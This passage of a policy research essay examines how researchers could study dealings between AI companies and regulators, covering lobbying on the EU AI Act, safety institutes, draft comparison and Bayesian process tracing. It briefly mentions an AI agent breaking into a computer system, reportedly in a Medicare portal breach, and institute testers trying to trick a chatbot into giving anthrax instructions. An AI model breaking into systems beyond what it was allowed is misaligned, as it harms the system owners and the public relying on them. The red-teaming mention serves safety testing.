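These figures cover people who build or study the technology. Comparable figures for AI policy are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of that research is funded by companies or by donors with a stake in the industry. One such donor is Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and an early investor in Anthropic. He is the main donor to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has funded a lot of AI-policy work.

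Funded work can still be sound. Deng and colleagues warned of symbolic compliance in the industry even though Microsoft Research employs most of their team. Funding probably affects which studies get done more than what they find. A company can use research on how its engineers should test for bias, but gains little from research on how its lawyers negotiate with the AI Office. A donor who fears a catastrophe within five years may prefer to fund a proposal for a new rule rather than fieldwork that will take three years. This explanation for the gap is plausible, but testing it would require knowing which projects funders turned down.

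Career incentives may also discourage this research. A computer scientist who could judge whether a company's answer to a regulator made sense can earn far more working at the company than studying it. Anyone who hopes to work there later also has a reason not to embarrass it.

Legal scholars, meanwhile, mostly earn recognition by arguing what the law should be, which they can do from published texts without anyone's permission. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) shows the uses and limits of researching from documents. It sets out a way to score countries' AI rules, but notes that its method favours features that governments can document, and leaves any comparison with enforcement and compliance records to later studies.

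Long observation takes years while AI models change in months, and people sometimes give this as another reason for the lack of research. Bamberger and Mulligan, for example, published their first results on privacy officers in 2011 and their book in 2015. But interview studies can be faster. Wei and colleagues held their interviews in two months and published them the same year. How officials decide whether to believe a company also changes more slowly than the models do, so a study of GPT-5's testing could still be useful after everyone has stopped using GPT-5.

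### Which causes older industries shared

Most of these obstacles existed in industries that researchers nevertheless managed to study. The table sets out how they did it.

| Obstacle | Where else it applied | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Aviation, banking and privacy | Downer used official reports, Behn and colleagues used loan records from the German central bank, and Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers |
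| Few companies | Aircraft manufacturing | Wrote case studies |
| Industry money | Banking, where some prominent economists also worked for banks | Published unflattering results anyway |
| Legal scholars' preference for proposals | Privacy | A few law professors, such as Bamberger and Waldman, did interviews |
| New laws | Banking, briefly | Waited for data to accumulate |

AI differs from other regulated industries most clearly in how new it is. American aviation regulators had been delegating work to manufacturers for about 80 years when Downer wrote about it. Behn and his colleagues had results within about a decade of Germany introducing its new bank rules in 2007. If research on AI regulation takes about as long as the banking study did, the first good studies of enforcement might appear in the mid-2030s.

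Little is known about older dealings, and secrecy explains this better than newness or anything else on the list. Companies made their commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, the British institute has been testing models since that year, and the workshops on the EU's Code of Practice ended in 2025. Researchers have had time to study all of these but have mostly seen them from outside.

Secrecy is also harder to overcome in AI than it was in aviation. Much of what outsiders know about Boeing and the FAA comes from people who could demand records, such as congressional auditors and accident investigators. A fatal crash almost automatically leads to a public investigation. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the European Commission sends questions and receives answers that the public can't read. As an exception, the Australian government released its messages about the Medicare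 breach, but only after a senator requested them.

Money and academic habits probably affect how many people try to do this research, but the privacy studies show that they don't stop a determined researcher. A lack of access to confidential records does. Over time there will be more enforcement decisions to study, but researchers won't learn how officials and companies reached them just by waiting.

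### The case that the gap is overstated

Some scholars think AI is less of a special case than this implies. Hendrix (2023), in *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed two of them, Michael Veale and Robert Gorwa, about their paper with Kira Matus. Veale argued that AI governance is not as new as people think, because governments already regulate the online platforms, data and computing through which AI reaches the world. He thought that focusing on the model itself would miss most of what matters.

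Gorwa drew on research into environmental and financial regulation, where industries can use voluntary codes to hold off binding law. He also thought companies that host AI models were repeating the early history of content moderation without learning from it, with chief executives deciding on Twitter which models to allow.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) applies two existing theories to the EU AI Act. In the first, the Brussels effect, European rules spread because global companies find it easier to follow them everywhere. In the second, experimentalist governance, regulators begin with open-ended rules and revise them as they learn. The paper finds that the Act fits the second theory better, because it is largely about procedure and leaves a lot open. Making this argument did not require access to a company or an official.

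This view is right about theory, since Stigler, Ayres and Braithwaite, and Edelman all explain a good deal about AI, and a researcher who ignored them would waste a lot of time. Veale's point also makes the gap smaller, because there is far more evidence if we count studies of employers, hospitals and platforms that use AI as well as studies of frontier developers.

But older research isn't enough to determine which of its theories applies to AI companies. The White House accord could be a first step towards regulation or a way of avoiding it, and there are examples of both in the research on voluntary codes. Gorwa's warning that codes can forestall law was reasonable in 2023, but California and New York have legislated since. Researchers would have to study the particular people and drafts involved, rather than rely on studies of banks, to learn whether the companies' promises delayed those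 laws, weakened them or gave legislators the idea.

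## What research on AI companies and the state would have to observe

Capture theory, responsive regulation and legal endogeneity predict different behavior by companies and officials. New research would be most useful on the four main questions where their predictions differ.

Researchers would have to observe who first interprets an unclear legal duty. Edelman's theory fits AI if companies usually do this and officials then adopt their reading, but it fits badly if officials write down their own reading before they hear the company's, even if the two agree. The published rule would look the same in both cases, so a researcher would need dated notes from each side.

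Researchers would also have to observe how much regulators can check for themselves. Australia had to rely on OpenAI to explain what the company's agent was doing in the Medicare portal. The European Commission can test a model itself, but only if it has the staff. A researcher could go through a company's answers to a regulator and record which claims officials checked, which they could have checked but didn't, and which they couldn't check.

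Responsive regulation works only if companies believe the regulator's threats. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models, because companies that refused might face stronger enforcement. Anthropic has since declined to submit a model to the British institute. Researchers would have to ask the staff who make these decisions what they thought would happen if their company refused.

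Researchers would also have to observe whether buying and promoting AI changes how the state regulates it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a government can use information about a model when it buys AI, designs policy and enforces rules. Researchers could examine whether a defence department that finds a fault in a supplier's model tells the regulator, or whether a minister who wants investment asks the regulator to wait.

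### Watching officials at work

The most direct study would put a researcher inside a testing institute or the EU's AI Office for about a year. Keith Hawkins did something similar when he accompanied British water-pollution officers on their rounds. The researcher would follow individual disagreements, such as a company's objection to a test result, from the first email to the final wording. She would sit in on meetings, read the drafts and interview both sides afterwards.

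Studying both the British institute and the AI Office would be better than studying either alone. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes their mandates as overlapping, but only the Office can threaten fines. If companies gave way more often to the Office than to the institute in similar disagreements, the threat of a fine would be a likely reason. If British testers softened their findings shortly before they needed access to a company's next model, that would suggest they depended on the company's goodwill. Officials in either place might also give way because a company's argument convinced them. An outside expert could then judge whether the argument was sound, which would help to distinguish learning from cultural capture.

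*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 *New York Times* article carried by The Star, describes four experts at the British institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. An institute that can show a journalist this kind of work could probably admit a vetted researcher, though its meetings with companies are more sensitive. Alumni of OpenAI and Google work there, so it would also be a good place to study shared outlook.

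Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) call *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* an ethnography, and it includes decision-makers in government. But it examines how individuals in many kinds of organisation experience and use power, not how one regulator reaches its decisions.

### Matching requests to drafts

Researchers can get drafts of a law more easily than they can get into meetings. They can list every requested change, note who asked for it and when, and check whether it appears in the next draft. The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act would suit this method. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, which loosens several digital laws. The European Parliament (2026) printed the Commission's text and its own changes side by side. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the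 AI Act*.

Campaigners have begun some of this research. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with papers from Google, Microsoft, Meta and their trade associations. Some of the matches are close. For example, the association DigitalEurope wanted to abolish mandatory registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed to drop it for systems that companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk.

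However, the comparison includes only requests that resemble the proposals, so it can't show how often officials refused. For example, Meta asked the EU to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement, but the duties on general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule. Other parties wanted some of the changes the companies wanted. The German government, like Google, asked for limits on people's right to see their own data, and the campaigners think insurers were mainly responsible for the looser rule on automated decisions.

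A study that stopped at the Commission's proposal would also miss later changes. The Commission wanted to give companies until 2 February 2027 to start marking AI-generated content, but the Parliament's position brought the deadline forward to 2 November 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The table uses invented numbers to show why the refusals matter. It assumes the researcher has internal papers showing which changes officials favoured before anyone asked for them.

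| Invented example | Companies' requests adopted | Civil society's requests adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Officials already favoured the change | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Officials did not favour it | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All requests | 52 of 100 (52%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The companies got 52 percent of what they asked for, but that figure is meaningless without the one for civil society, which was 24 percent. Even comparing the two is misleading here, since the companies did better only because more of their requests were for changes officials already wanted. When officials did not favour a change, each group got its way 10 percent of the time. If the companies had won 16 of their 40 requests that officials did not favour (40 percent), while civil society still won 10 percent, the gap would be good evidence that companies had more influence. It would not yet show capture,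 since the companies might have had better arguments.

This test would miss any influence companies had on officials' views before the first draft. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) accepted the same limit in *Interest group success in the European Union*, a study of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups. They measured whether outcomes on 112 issues moved towards or away from what each group wanted. They also warned that a group may get what it wants by luck.

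Business did worse than citizen groups overall, but better when an issue caused little conflict or the European Parliament had a smaller role. Dür and his colleagues argue that business did worse because the Commission usually proposed new regulation, which citizen groups wanted and business opposed. In the omnibus, the Commission proposed loosening rules, so companies might do well without being any more powerful than before.

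Software could help researchers work through the volume of lobbying text. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained a document in which Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of suggested changes to the AI Act. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues used a program to compare lobbies' position papers with members' speeches, then checked the links it found against retweets and published meetings. Given a confirmed link and an unconfirmed one, their best method would rank the confirmed link higher about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is accurate enough to suggest which passages a person should read.

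### Finding out why a clause changed

Researchers can find a suspicious change by matching drafts, but they need another method to explain it. They could use process tracing, which tests rival explanations of a single case against the evidence each would leave. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, show how to do this with probabilities.

They want the rival explanations to be concrete. "Capture" and "no capture" are not enough, because capture can be absent in many ways that would leave different evidence. Suppose officials delete a requirement for outside testing from a draft. A company may have pressed them to drop a rule that the officials thought was in the public interest, which comes close to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Or the company may have convinced them that there were too few qualified testers. A researcher with no reason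 to prefer either explanation starts by giving each a probability of 50 percent.

She then finds a message in which an official calls the requirement workable but says it has to go because the company is threatening to keep its product out of Europe. She thinks she would find such a message with probability 0.6 if the capture explanation is true. (It is well below 1 because officials may not write such things down.) If the other explanation is true, she puts the probability at 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of capture:

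(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

Now suppose she finds only an email in which the company asks for the deletion. Companies send such emails whether or not they have a good case, so she raises the second figure to 0.4:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

The important number is the ratio between the two figures, which is 6 for the message and 1.5 for the email. If the ratio were 1, the document would leave her at 50 percent, however incriminating it looked.

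Much of the evidence on AI companies is about as likely to appear when officials rely too heavily on a company as when they don't (a likelihood ratio close to 1). In *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), *TIME* reported from documents that OpenAI had tried to weaken the AI Act. OpenAI replied that it had commented "at the request of policymakers", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. Officials would have asked for those comments whether they relied too heavily on OpenAI or were carefully consulting everyone.

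The same problem applies to the delays in the 2026 amendments. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) says they followed both sustained industry pressure and concern that the EU would not publish its guidance in time. The trade association CCIA asked for a delay until at least 12 months after the guidance was available, so its request fits either explanation. A Commission plan for a delay that predated the lobbying would be more useful for distinguishing between them.

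Fairfield and Charman also advise treating testimony as evidence that someone said something, which may or may not be true. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote a court document in which Google claimed to have been "successful in slowing down and delaying" an EU privacy law. This is strong evidence that Google tried to delay the law, but a lobbyist might claim success to impress her managers even if governments had stalled the law for their own reasons.

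A second message that was equally strong evidence and independent of the first would raise the probability of capture from 86 to 97 percent, but one that only forwarded the first would add almost nothing.

Fairfield and Charman admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary. A reader who began at 20 percent would reach only 60 percent after seeing the stronger document. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) defend the method against critics who doubt that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In disputes about AI companies, the method would at least show whether two people disagree about how common capture is or about how a captured official would behave.

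### Careers and contacts

A researcher who wanted to know whether a whole office favoured certain companies could compare its officials' decisions with their jobs and contacts. AI regulators make few major decisions but many small ones, such as whether to extend a deadline, accept a redaction or drop a question. The researcher could build a register that lists each small decision with the official's past and later employers and recent meetings with the company.

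The researcher could then compare how the same official treated different companies, and check whether this changed once the official began looking for a job. If the official was lenient only towards a future employer, that would suggest career interests. Cultural capture would be a better fit if officials with similar backgrounds were lenient towards every company.

The register should also include places where people train before joining a company or the state. GovAI, an AI-policy research organisation, reports that in 2025 alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Staff at a company and a regulator could share an outlook because they trained in the same place, even if nobody had moved between the two.

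Counts of meetings are hard to interpret unless researchers also know what officials decided afterwards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that in 2023 corporate interests accounted for 66 percent of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the AI Act, and 86 percent of those that senior Commission officials held. These figures show who got a hearing but not whether it affected the Act, because companies may ask for the most meetings when they are losing.

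### One company under several governments

AI companies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one cooperates more than another. A researcher could avoid part of this problem by taking one company and comparing what it told several governments about the same incident or model release, and when. If OpenAI gave earlier and fuller notice to governments that could fine it for silence, the threat of a fine would probably be the reason. If it told every government the same thing at the same time, it might be following its own policy or writing every notice to satisfy the strictest government.

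The 72-hour reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act will help separate these explanations once it takes effect in January 2027. If a company then starts reporting faster to New York but not to Australia, the law is the likely cause. If it reports faster to both, a researcher would need to know whether the company's internal instructions mention the New York deadline.

Researchers could make the same comparison for lobbying. The Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations alleges that large technology companies coordinate their lobbying in the EU and the United States, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies*. A researcher could check whether a company tells one government that safety tests are too immature to put into law while telling another that its own tests make a law unnecessary.

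### Court and parliamentary records

Lawsuits can bring out documents that a company would not volunteer. Bommasani and colleagues describe how litigation exposed tobacco companies' internal research, which confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly emphasised uncertainty. California's suit against OpenAI could produce similar records about AI if it gets far enough.

A researcher could then compare each statement the company made to a regulator with what its staff knew at the time. If they knew much more than they told the regulator, the company was withholding information. If they knew little more, a duty to disclose would not have helped much, and the regulator would have needed better testing. Disputes that reach court are unusual, though, so they can't show how common either problem is.

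Parliamentary records cover more ordinary dealings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 for shared assumptions about AI, including ones that reflected the industry's view of the public interest. The next step would be to record when each argument first appeared in a company's submissions and when legislators first used it. If legislators used it first, the company may have been telling them what they wanted to hear.

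Researchers could also test Edelman's theory by adapting the method that Krieger and colleagues used on court opinions. They would record whether judges and legislators ask if a company's safety framework worked or only whether it has one. Edelman's theory predicts that asking only whether a company has a framework will become more common as frameworks spread.

### Access and the right to publish

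Most of these studies need permission from a regulator or company. The access agreement should let it check a manuscript for mistakes and dangerous details within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, but not veto the conclusions. An independent referee could settle disputes about redactions. The researcher should also be free to say what she asked for and did not get, as Transluce can under its agreement with OpenAI.

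Protecting sources is harder in a small field. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists ten interviewees by type of employer, kind of work and country, and leaves out demographic details. Someone who tests models for biological risks at the British institute might still be identifiable from such a list, because few people do that job. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports on an expert workshop held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The rule encourages people to speak freely, but readers can't judge whether a speaker had a reason to mislead. A trusted archive could hold the names so that a second researcher, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, could check the interviews.

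Some researchers also need legal protection. Companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbour", according to Bommasani and colleagues. This protection, similar to what outside cybersecurity testers have, would help researchers check a company's technical claims, but it would not let them observe the company's meetings with officials.

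Other laws could give researchers access to the data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks. A similar rule for frontier AI could cover incident reports and past versions of safety frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that some information should go only to a government agency or an accredited auditor. The rule could add vetted academics to that list.

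A simple publication duty, like the one behind Germany's lobby register, can give researchers access to companies' lobbying papers. The campaigners who studied the Digital Omnibus found papers from Google and Microsoft in the register, but getting Meta's 134 pages took a freedom-of-information request. Companies can avoid such a duty by phoning officials instead, so officials should also have to record calls about draft rules.

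Sensitive records could be released after a delay. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that once committee members knew the transcripts would become public, the less experienced ones prepared more thoroughly but took less part in open debate. A testing institute could still publish transcripts of its meetings with companies after a similar delay, permanently removing anything that would help an attacker. But researchers will be able to read in 2031 how officials handled this year's breaches only if someone is keeping a full record now.
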